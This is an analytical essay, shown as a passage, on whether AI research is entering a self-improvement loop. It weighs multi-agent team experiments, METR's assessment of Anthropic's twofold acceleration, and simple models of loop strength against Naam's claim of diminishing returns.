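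Reducing the return further makes sense only if AI agents get in each other's way more than people do. If λ were 0.6 for people and 0.3 for agents, the return would fall from 1.25 to 0.63, but if λ were 0.6 for both, it would stay at 1.25.

The same caution applies to Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. The model behind it derives the return to research from past growth, so the estimate already includes crowding among people. Parallel agents would widen the gap only if they crowd each other more than people do. But Naam's argument doesn't depend on a wider gap. He raises parallel agents as a possible way around diminishing returns, and they don't provide one if crowding reduces their returns as much as it does people's.

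Ord's estimate suggests that agents working in parallel suffer about the same penalty. Clark concludes from it that swarms behave much like teams of people. Agents may have an advantage, because they can pass on a complete record of what they have tried, while people forget and leave for other companies. But copies of one model are more alike than human colleagues, so they are more likely to have the same idea at the same time.

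The speed of the increase could also matter. The leading AI companies hired rapidly, but newcomers still had time to specialize and open up new lines of work. A company that automated its research could multiply its workforce a thousandfold within weeks, before anyone found enough separate problems for the new agents. The λ that fits past, gradual growth may be too high for such a sudden jump.

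## Experiments with teams of agents

Most controlled experiments with teams of AI agents use fewer than ten, while the title of Naam's October essay refers to a million. The results range from large gains to large losses, depending mainly on how much computing power each agent gets and whether the agents can detect whether they are making progress.

### Debates and small teams

Five agents that discuss a problem use at least five times as much computing as one agent that answers once, so they may do better only because they make more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies for this effect. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared once the single model could also answer several times.

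In one of the nine studies, a single run answered 67.0% of the questions correctly on average. Five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a majority vote among their answers from before the debate reached 74.7%, so the debate lowered the group's accuracy. Discussion adds little here because every agent has read the same question and has no new evidence to give the others. It only lets them think for longer, which one agent can do alone.

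*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that success on seven tasks rose as identical agents were added, but the gain from each extra agent soon fell to almost nothing. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups whose performance peaks at a certain size and then declines. On logic problems, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, fell by 27% as the group grew from one agent to eight, while token use grew with the square of the number of agents.

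These results fit Naam's claim that the gains from parallel agents shrink quickly and may stop. Whether they stop matters a lot for his billion-agent chart. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes testing this with a small pilot, by estimating how many members of a team contribute independent evidence and whether that number keeps growing or hits a ceiling. The Ringelmann effect is an old finding that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone.

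Questions with a fixed answer are a poor stand-in for research, in which agents act and observe the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested teams of up to four agents on six benchmarks that involve using tools, with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent it was compared with.

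On financial analysis, a coordinator with several assistants raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the same structure cut the success rate from 57% to 28%, because the work had to happen in sequence. One agent looked up a recipe that any of them could have found instantly, another checked an inventory that all of them could see, and the third did the only necessary step. Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, and the number of agents had no significant effect of its own.

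Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. If that held generally, teams would become less useful as models improved. But *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the effect is no longer statistically significant under a stricter test that allows for related results. Kim and colleagues themselves offer the threshold only as a practical rule. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old.

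At least one test has reached the scale that Naam writes about. Tech Jack Solutions' *2 Million AI Agents, No Collective Intelligence* describes a trial of MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with reportedly 2 million members. The network failed to outperform a single leading model on complex reasoning tasks. The result is weak evidence about research teams, because agents on a social network have no common project.

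### Teams that build on each other's discoveries

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence against Naam in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They gave identical agents the same goal and a shared folder, with no leader or assigned roles. Each agent had to claim an approach that no other agent had taken and post its results, including failures, in a common log. It could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then had to keep one variation of its own.

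The first experiment used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls by experimenting, and what it learns on one level helps on the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 games, and a game counted as solved if any agent in the group cleared every level.

| Group size | Games solved by separate agents | Games solved by a communicating team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
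|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

A team therefore performed as well as four to seven times as many separate agents, and the advantage was greater for the larger team. The teams used about twice as many output tokens as the same number of separate agents, but separate agents would have needed about four to five times as many tokens as the teams to match their performance.

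The most important result comes from one game, LP85. All 64 attempts by agents working alone failed, while five-agent teams solved it 65% of the time. More turns alone don't explain the difference, because when Park and colleagues gave one agent five times the usual number of actions, it still did far worse than the team. Communication made these agents more intelligent, in Naam's sense, as well as faster.

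The exact multiples, 13 and 33, are less certain because they depend heavily on two successful solo runs. Five-agent teams solved only four of the 25 games, and the published rates imply that on each of two of those four, exactly one of the 64 solo attempts succeeded. One more solo success on each of those two games would have cut the multiples to about 9 and 21, though the team's advantage would still have grown with its size.

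A team's growing advantage over *separate* agents also doesn't by itself mean increasing returns. From three agents to five, the share of games solved rose 1.7-fold, roughly in proportion to the number of agents, but total output tokens tripled. Park and colleagues warn that returns may diminish beyond five agents.

They then turned to harder engineering problems. In one, agents write a program that packs polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares like the pieces in Tetris, into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the average share of the rectangle that the pieces fill. In three-hour runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, and the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. The two groups used the same total number of agent-hours. Four agents running the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 had set the previous record of 0.894.

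The log of the winning run shows three agents building on one another's work. The first proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most squares already filled, but its program was too slow to make much use of the idea. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every rotation of each piece. A third then extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box. The strongest single agent also tried the contact rule, but didn't get results as good from it in three hours.

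Park and colleagues compare the best run of each kind, so this result shows what a lucky team can reach, and a typical team may do much worse. With 72 hours instead of three, the better of two four-agent Sonnet teams reached only 0.910, though this was still above the 0.891 reached by the best of 12 single agents.

The last task is the closest to AI research. Agents had 96 hours to write the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents produced a program of 1,957 bytes, while the best of four agents working separately reached 3,160. The team's final design combined two lines of work, one of which had fallen behind and could no longer have won alone.

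The team also beat the best known human solution, which was 2,461 bytes. But that solution was easy to beat, since Park and colleagues produced it themselves by compressing a small open-source model from 2024. The comparison with separate agents is more informative, because those agents had the same model, time and feedback as the team.

### When separate agents do better

Teams are at a disadvantage at the start, when the agents are reading each other's messages but have little to share. On ARC-AGI-3, separate agents were ahead until each had used about 400,000 output tokens. In the compression task, the team trailed for the first hour.

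If its budget is too small, a team never catches up with a single agent. Park and colleagues divided one agent's budget of actions among a team of five, and on LP85 that team got no further than the first level, doing worse than a single agent with the whole budget. Small budgets probably explain much of the disagreement with Kim and colleagues, who also made each team share a single agent's budget.

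Both situations can arise in the self-improvement loop. A company that splits a fixed supply of computing among a growing number of agents faces the same constraint as Kim's teams. If better algorithms reduce the computing each agent needs, the company can add agents without cutting any agent's budget, as in the experiments where Park's teams did well.

Teams also need a reliable way to check their progress. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 practical computing tasks, and its official check runs only after the agents have finished. One agent working alone succeeded on 52.5% of the tasks. When two agents worked separately, at least one succeeded on 62.4%, while a team of two succeeded on 60.7%. The tests that agents could run while working were often incomplete. In a task about setting up a mailing list, for example, the available test covered subscribing but not unsubscribing.

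The comparison is a little unfair to the team, which had to submit a single answer, while the two separate agents submitted one each and counted as successful if either was right. Someone who had to choose between their answers without knowing which was correct would do worse than 62.4%, so the team may be more useful in practice even though it scored lower.

Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If five agents pursue only two different approaches, they are effectively a team of two, which is why Park and colleagues forced their agents to start from different ideas.

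### Groups that ignore what one member knows

Sharing works only if agents mention what they know and the others take it seriously. Psychologists test this with "hidden profile" tasks, which *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) adapted for language models. The facts known to every member favor the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the facts that individual members hold.

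In Anthropic's version, four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, then voted between two options. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of trials (400 per model), which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the test, were right about 85% of the time.

Human groups often fail in the same way, because they talk about what everyone already knows. In *Why one AI is better than four*, Azhar and Warren (2026) blame the agents' failure on their similarity and on their lack of institutions that protect a lone dissenter, such as a reputation for having been right before. Azhar and Warren don't know why Mythos 5 did so much better.

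A research group rarely faces evidence arranged to mislead it, so the low scores exaggerate the problem. A company can also avoid the problem by giving one agent all the facts, but there may be too many for one agent to read if thousands of agents have been running experiments for weeks. A decisive result that contradicts the other agents' findings could then go unnoticed in the log.

The jump from 36% to 85% also makes any forecast based on older teams less reliable. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) pointed out that many teams were ordinary models with elaborate instructions, and predicted that companies would begin training agents to cooperate, a possibility Naam allows for.

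Results in Anthropic's larger experiments depended heavily on the task. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Running Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, at a roughly constant rate. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its finds were in parts of the code where the separate agents had not been told to look. Within the same parts, both methods needed similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The same kind of team running a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 41 flaws.

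Finding flaws is easy to divide among agents, because missing one flaw doesn't prevent them from finding others. Building software is harder to divide, because every part has to fit the rest. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game in 12 hours, and every game was bad. As the teams grew, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and got most of their changes accepted.

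Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are the same models that worked well together at packing shapes. Park's teams were much smaller, which may account for part of the difference in results. They also had a score that each agent could use to check whether a colleague's change was an improvement, whereas no program can measure whether a game is fun.

### The Navier–Stokes swarm

The largest success for a team of agents is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down by producing infinite speeds. According to the company's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI set groups of agents to work on 1 September on all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others. About 100 agents spent some 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and answered an important question about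 them.

That success persuaded OpenAI's staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution to work from. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the answer had received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the agents on this problem had exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars".

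OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the swarm contributed to the result, because it gives no results for smaller groups or for the same number of agents working separately. The agents also ran on a new model that was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced the new model with a further trained version during the run. People chose which problem to pursue and when to spread ideas between groups. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the mathematical approach.

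Even if the swarm was essential, it may have only made the work faster. Suppose the parallelization penalty is in the middle of the usual range, with a λ of 0.5. A team of 10,000 would then work 100 times as fast as one agent, so a single agent would have needed about a year to do what the team did in 88 hours. Naam's distinction holds if the agent could have kept making progress for that long. But if it would have got stuck permanently, as the single agents did on LP85, the swarm made success possible.

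Other results from the same months suggest that the model matters more. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI reported that an early version of Astra had solved ten open problems. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost outside customers roughly $2,000. Many of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

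This evidence also has gaps. One prompt can start many agents, so an answer that took a single prompt didn't necessarily come from a single agent. The problems also differ enormously in difficulty, and a company would naturally use a swarm on the hardest ones. The cheap results still show that a strong model can make new discoveries without thousands of other agents.

ARC-AGI-3 allows a closer comparison because the task is the same, and there a better model achieved far more than teamwork did. Working in teams of five raised the share of games Sonnet 4.6 solved from under 1% to 8%, while Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily.

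That supports Naam's preference for intelligence over numbers, but swarms could still matter to the self-improvement loop. If a team can do today what a single agent will be able to do only with the next model, the team's discoveries can help build that model. Park and colleagues mention a much smaller case, in which an exchange between two of Anthropic's agents produced the key idea for an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Conversation between agents can therefore produce conceptual advances, though one example doesn't show how often it does, or whether 10,000 agents would produce them more often than two.

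### From checkable tasks to AI research

Teams do best when agents can quickly tell whether a change helped. For example, a packing program had two seconds for each of 70 test cases, so a full check took little more than two minutes. Proofs and some AI research, such as making a training program faster, are also easy to check.

A new way of training a model is much harder to check, partly because results can vary between runs even if nothing has changed. Park and colleagues chose ARC-AGI-3 partly for this reason. They write that in real research, a genuine conceptual advance may move the measured result so little that it is lost in the noise.

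Noise is a bigger problem for large teams. Suppose each agent tests one change, none of the changes has any effect, and the scores vary only by chance. The best of 10 scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of a million almost five. A team that adopts the highest-scoring change would then spread a useless change to every agent. Repeating the most promising experiments solves this, and a shared log saves some chip time by keeping agents from repeating each other's failures. But the repeated tests also use chip time, and the more agents there are, the more convincing the best fluke looks and the harder it is to dismiss.

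Choosing a research direction is even harder to check, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. In this way it is more like Anthropic's fantasy game than the packing task. Results from mathematics and compression are therefore good evidence that teams can speed up the parts of AI research that a program can score, but much weaker evidence that they can speed up the rest.

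Even within the scorable part, it is unclear how long teams would keep finding improvements. METR observes that on AI research tests such as RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Its NanoGPT agents stalled in the same way. Park's single agents also leveled off in the packing task while the teams were still improving. The two experiments could be combined by giving a communicating team and a set of separate agents the same budget to speed up NanoGPT. If the team kept improving after the separate agents had stalled, METR's result would understate what AI can already contribute to the loop.

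## Whether AI progress is speeding up

If the self-improvement loop is already strong, AI companies' models should be improving faster than they used to. In September, Naam saw no sign of this. His essay's table of contents includes the entry "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration" and another entry on how better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. The first claim can mean that progress isn't speeding up at all or only that there is no runaway acceleration. Naam's thesis requires only the second reading.

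Naam compares measured progress with *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, and with METR's time horizons, and finds that real research differs greatly from both. But that comparison mostly shows how good AI is at real research, and AI can be poor at it while improving quickly. Suppose the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four months, both on benchmarks and in real work. The 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI is about five doublings, so agents' performance on real work would trail their benchmark performance by about 20 months while improving just as fast.

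The heading was already doubtful if taken literally. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. Epoch fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and one that steepens towards infinity, and checked which best predicted results it had left out of the fitting. It traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This finding contradicts the heading, but it is compatible with the thesis that self-improvement faces diminishing returns, because a new kind of model can speed up progress without a self-improvement loop.

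At the end of his October essay, Naam made a set of predictions, which he called the Anthropic test, about data that Anthropic had just released. He also said what would change his mind. Seventeen days later, METR published much more detailed evidence about Anthropic.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

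The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they also saw benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released, and the date each became available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

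No outside client appears to have commissioned the study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under what it called an "unpaid agreement for AI R&D assessment". METR controlled the methods and conclusions of the November report, while Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything that wasn't public.

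Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is "hard to say exactly".

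Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than usual. METR has at least been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2, and calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

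### How firm the twofold estimate is

The public part of METR's case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newer trend in METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the index alone whether the acceleration is slight or dramatic.

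The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, so some of the apparent acceleration may not be real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading.

The choice of index matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch's index depends more on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's index most closely because he thinks coding and agentic skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. But a rise in that index could reflect only the narrow acceleration in coding and AI research that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

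METR's baseline may also be unusually low. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of the period before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. If the normal rate was 18 points a year, for example, 29 points would be a 1.6-fold acceleration.

### A single jump or a lasting change

A single large improvement can steepen a trend line. Suppose a company's models usually gain 15 points a year, but one unusually good model adds an extra 10. The company gains 25 points that year, then 15 again the next year if nothing else has changed.

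Claude Mythos Preview looked like such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with more computation than the trend predicts, since leaked information placed it in a new tier of models larger than Opus. If so, progress could slow again as computation returned to trend. The essay also notes that Anthropic may optimize its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch's.

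The unreleased models are evidence that progress did more than jump once. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped at Mythos and kept the same pace before and after. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation because they continue along the steeper line. METR is also confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, though one large model could still account for part of it.

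A jump at Mythos followed by a steeper trend fits METR's graph well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph this way and found that the new slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. This would be a lasting acceleration, but smaller than METR's headline figure.

Naam's claim was therefore easier to defend in September than it is now. Someone looking only at the public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace of progress was unchanged, apart from one jump.

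### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. The evidence behind this judgment is mostly secret, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

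In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considers this very loose evidence, and Anthropic itself calls its eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Still, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a number of this size is about what a doubling of overall progress would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has four steps:

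1. Capability depends on training computation as well as algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips stay on trend, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold.
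3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.
4. After several months at that pace, the boost to labor may have to be about tenfold.

The third step is Naam's own point that keeping up the pace requires better AI. Suppose research effort in the Jones model is tripling every year, with λ and β both at 0.5, and then suddenly quadruples before going back to its old growth rate. The speed of algorithmic progress doubles at once, but it falls to 1.4 times its earlier speed after a year and 1.2 times after two. A company that stays at double speed must therefore be getting steadily more help. Naam and Cotra agree about diminishing returns, but Cotra thinks AI's help has been growing fast enough to more than offset them.

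Cotra's tenfold boost applies only to labor, so it isn't equivalent to the tenfold rise in research productivity that Cunningham and colleagues calculated the loop would need over 16 ECI points to reach the threshold. If chips matter as much as labor and their supply stays on trend, ten times as much labor raises total research effort about 3.2-fold.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the acceleration. According to a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did.

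This is a serious objection because it explains why the two changes are so alike without needing a self-improvement loop. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. However, METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning, the method used to train reasoning models, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check how it ruled out the alternative. OpenAI's record could help test the objection, because OpenAI's progress should accelerate a second time if coding agents now speed up research substantially.

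Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI helped but thinks METR gives it too much credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

> software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to increase computing power for experiments in the same proportion. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the resulting gain and chips for 45%. Applying that split to METR's estimate reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%.

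METR's confidence about training computation doesn't settle this, because a company can run more experiments without making its training runs larger. Anthropic was certainly buying computing power quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, though some or all of that may have served customers. However, Tadepalli's split probably gives chips too much credit, because it assumes that Anthropic could expand research computing as fast as AI raised its researchers' productivity. If chips were scarce, research computing would have grown more slowly than that, and more of the credit would go to AI.

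### The warning in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic itself raised the possibility of a large acceleration in the documents for its public share sale. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that, in a revised version from early November, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress" attributable to AI.

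The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, and has two conditions. First, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. Second, AI's automation of research, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause of the speedup.

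Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. But METR compares recent progress with an average over 19 months, while the policy compares it with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate. If that rate was higher than the average, Anthropic may still be below the threshold even if METR's estimate is correct.

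A warning in a share offering is weak evidence about the pace of research, because companies list possible events partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic also has a reason to tell investors that its research is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the core of the company's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

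### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

Even a loop below the threshold speeds up progress while outside inputs keep growing, so the size of the acceleration can be used to estimate the strength of the loop. The calculation below is an illustration, not METR's or Naam's own. Let G₀ be the growth in capability that people, chips and money would produce without AI's help, and G the total growth. A loop of strength L returns L × G as further growth, so:

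> G = G₀ + L × G, and therefore G = G₀ / (1 − L)

If L is below 1, the loop multiplies growth by 1/(1 − L). G includes growth from larger training runs and better algorithms, since both make AI more capable. ECI points per year are a suitable measure of G because equal percentage gains in computation add roughly equal numbers of points.

METR's central estimate is that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI's contribution alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast, which gives an L of 1 − 1/1.8, or about 0.44.

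| Estimate | Growth with AI's help, relative to growth without it | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| Naam: loop 5 to 10 times too weak | 1.1 to 1.25 times | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| METR, if progress is 1.3 times as fast | 1.24 times | 0.19 |
| METR, with all developers' models (1.4 times) | 1.32 times | 0.24 |
| METR's twofold estimate, with Tadepalli's 44% share | 1.44 times | 0.31 |
| METR's twofold estimate, with an 80% share | 1.8 times | 0.44 |
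| Cunningham and colleagues' calibration | 2.4 times | 0.59 |
| METR, if progress is 3 times as fast | 2.6 times | 0.62 |

At METR's central estimate of 0.44, the loop would have to be about 2.3 times as strong to sustain itself, rather than the 5 to 10 times that Naam's estimate implies. This suggests that Naam is right that the loop falls short of sustaining itself but overestimates how far short. His estimate is still possible, because the low end of METR's range falls just inside his. If nostalgebraist's explanation is correct, Anthropic's acceleration is not evidence of a loop, and even Naam's estimate of the loop's strength could be too high.

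Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is AI alone doubling the pace of progress, which corresponds to an L of 0.5. A company can therefore meet the threshold with a loop only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

The formula assumes that AI contributed nothing to research in the earlier period, which is not quite true. If L was already 0.1 before October 2025, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.11. A further 1.8-fold increase brings AI's total effect to twofold and raises the estimate of the current L from 0.44 to 0.5.

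It also assumes that growth has settled at its new rate. If it hasn't, the estimate of L could be too high or too low. A sudden burst of extra help speeds up progress more at first than it does later, as in the example where a doubling faded to 1.4 times within a year. L would then be lower than the formula implies. But if the loop has only recently become strong, most of its effect is still to come, and L would be higher. For example, if the help from better AI has gone round the loop only once, growth is 1 + L times the old rate, so a 1.8-fold increase implies an L of 0.8.

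For the same reason, a twofold acceleration doesn't rule out a loop above the threshold. With an L of 1.1, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast after one pass through the loop, which is well within METR's range, and it would then keep accelerating. Anthropic has used several generations of models since October 2025, so the loop has probably run more than once, but nobody outside the company knows how much each generation contributed to the next.

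The last assumption is that the elasticities stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI's effect on research to grow as models improve, and the formula is very sensitive to such growth. An L of 0.44 makes progress 1.8 times as fast, an L of 0.72 makes it 3.6 times as fast, and an L of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. Progress could double in speed again while L stayed well below the threshold.

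Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra goes further and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her extrapolation holds only if AI's contribution keeps outpacing the growing difficulty of research, and a single doubling isn't enough evidence that it will.

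The pace in 2027 should be more informative. If Anthropic's models keep gaining about 29 points a year, the self-improvement loop is probably still below the threshold. A fall back towards 15 would suggest that the recent speedup was a one-time jump or a temporary burst. A rise to 40 or 50, without a matching increase in research chips, would be much harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate.

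## Other routes to superintelligence

Naam's estimate covers only the software part of the self-improvement loop, as it was in 2026. Very capable AI could still arrive if that part gets stronger, if revenue and chips drive a wider loop, or if ordinary progress continues for long enough.

### How the loop could strengthen

Naam devotes a section of his September essay to what could accelerate progress, and he wants to stay open to breakthroughs that would change the outlook. In his October essay, he names two possibilities: better teamwork among agents and the conceptual advances he expects a self-sustaining loop to need. He adds that hardware, investment and economic growth have their own feedback loops, which his October calculation leaves out.

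A breakthrough would strengthen the loop only if each later gain in ability brought more research than before, for example because models had learned to judge which experiments are worth running. A training method that triples algorithmic efficiency is worth about a year of normal progress, but if it leaves the elasticities unchanged, the loop stays as weak as before.

The loop could also strengthen without any breakthrough, as AI takes over more of the work. Patel cites a report by Anthropic that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If that work took no human time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. At a share of 50% it would be twice as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 95% twenty times. The last few percent add far more speed than the first few, so the speed-up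 at 26% may be a poor guide to the speed-up at 95%. Real speed-ups would be smaller, because people still supervise the work Claude leads and experiments still need chips.

Even a loop that passes the threshold can drop back below it and produce only a temporary growth spurt. Cunningham and colleagues model a case where AI improves one part of the training process but not another. Suppose training an AI takes 100 units of computation, split equally between the two parts.

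| Efficiency gain in the part AI improves | Total computation | Overall gain | Effect of a further 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2-fold | 75 | 1.3-fold | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 55 | 1.8-fold | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 50.5 | 2-fold | 0.01% |

After a tenfold gain, the improved part uses so little computation that improving it further hardly matters. By then, a loop that started with a strength of 1.5 would have fallen to about 0.27.

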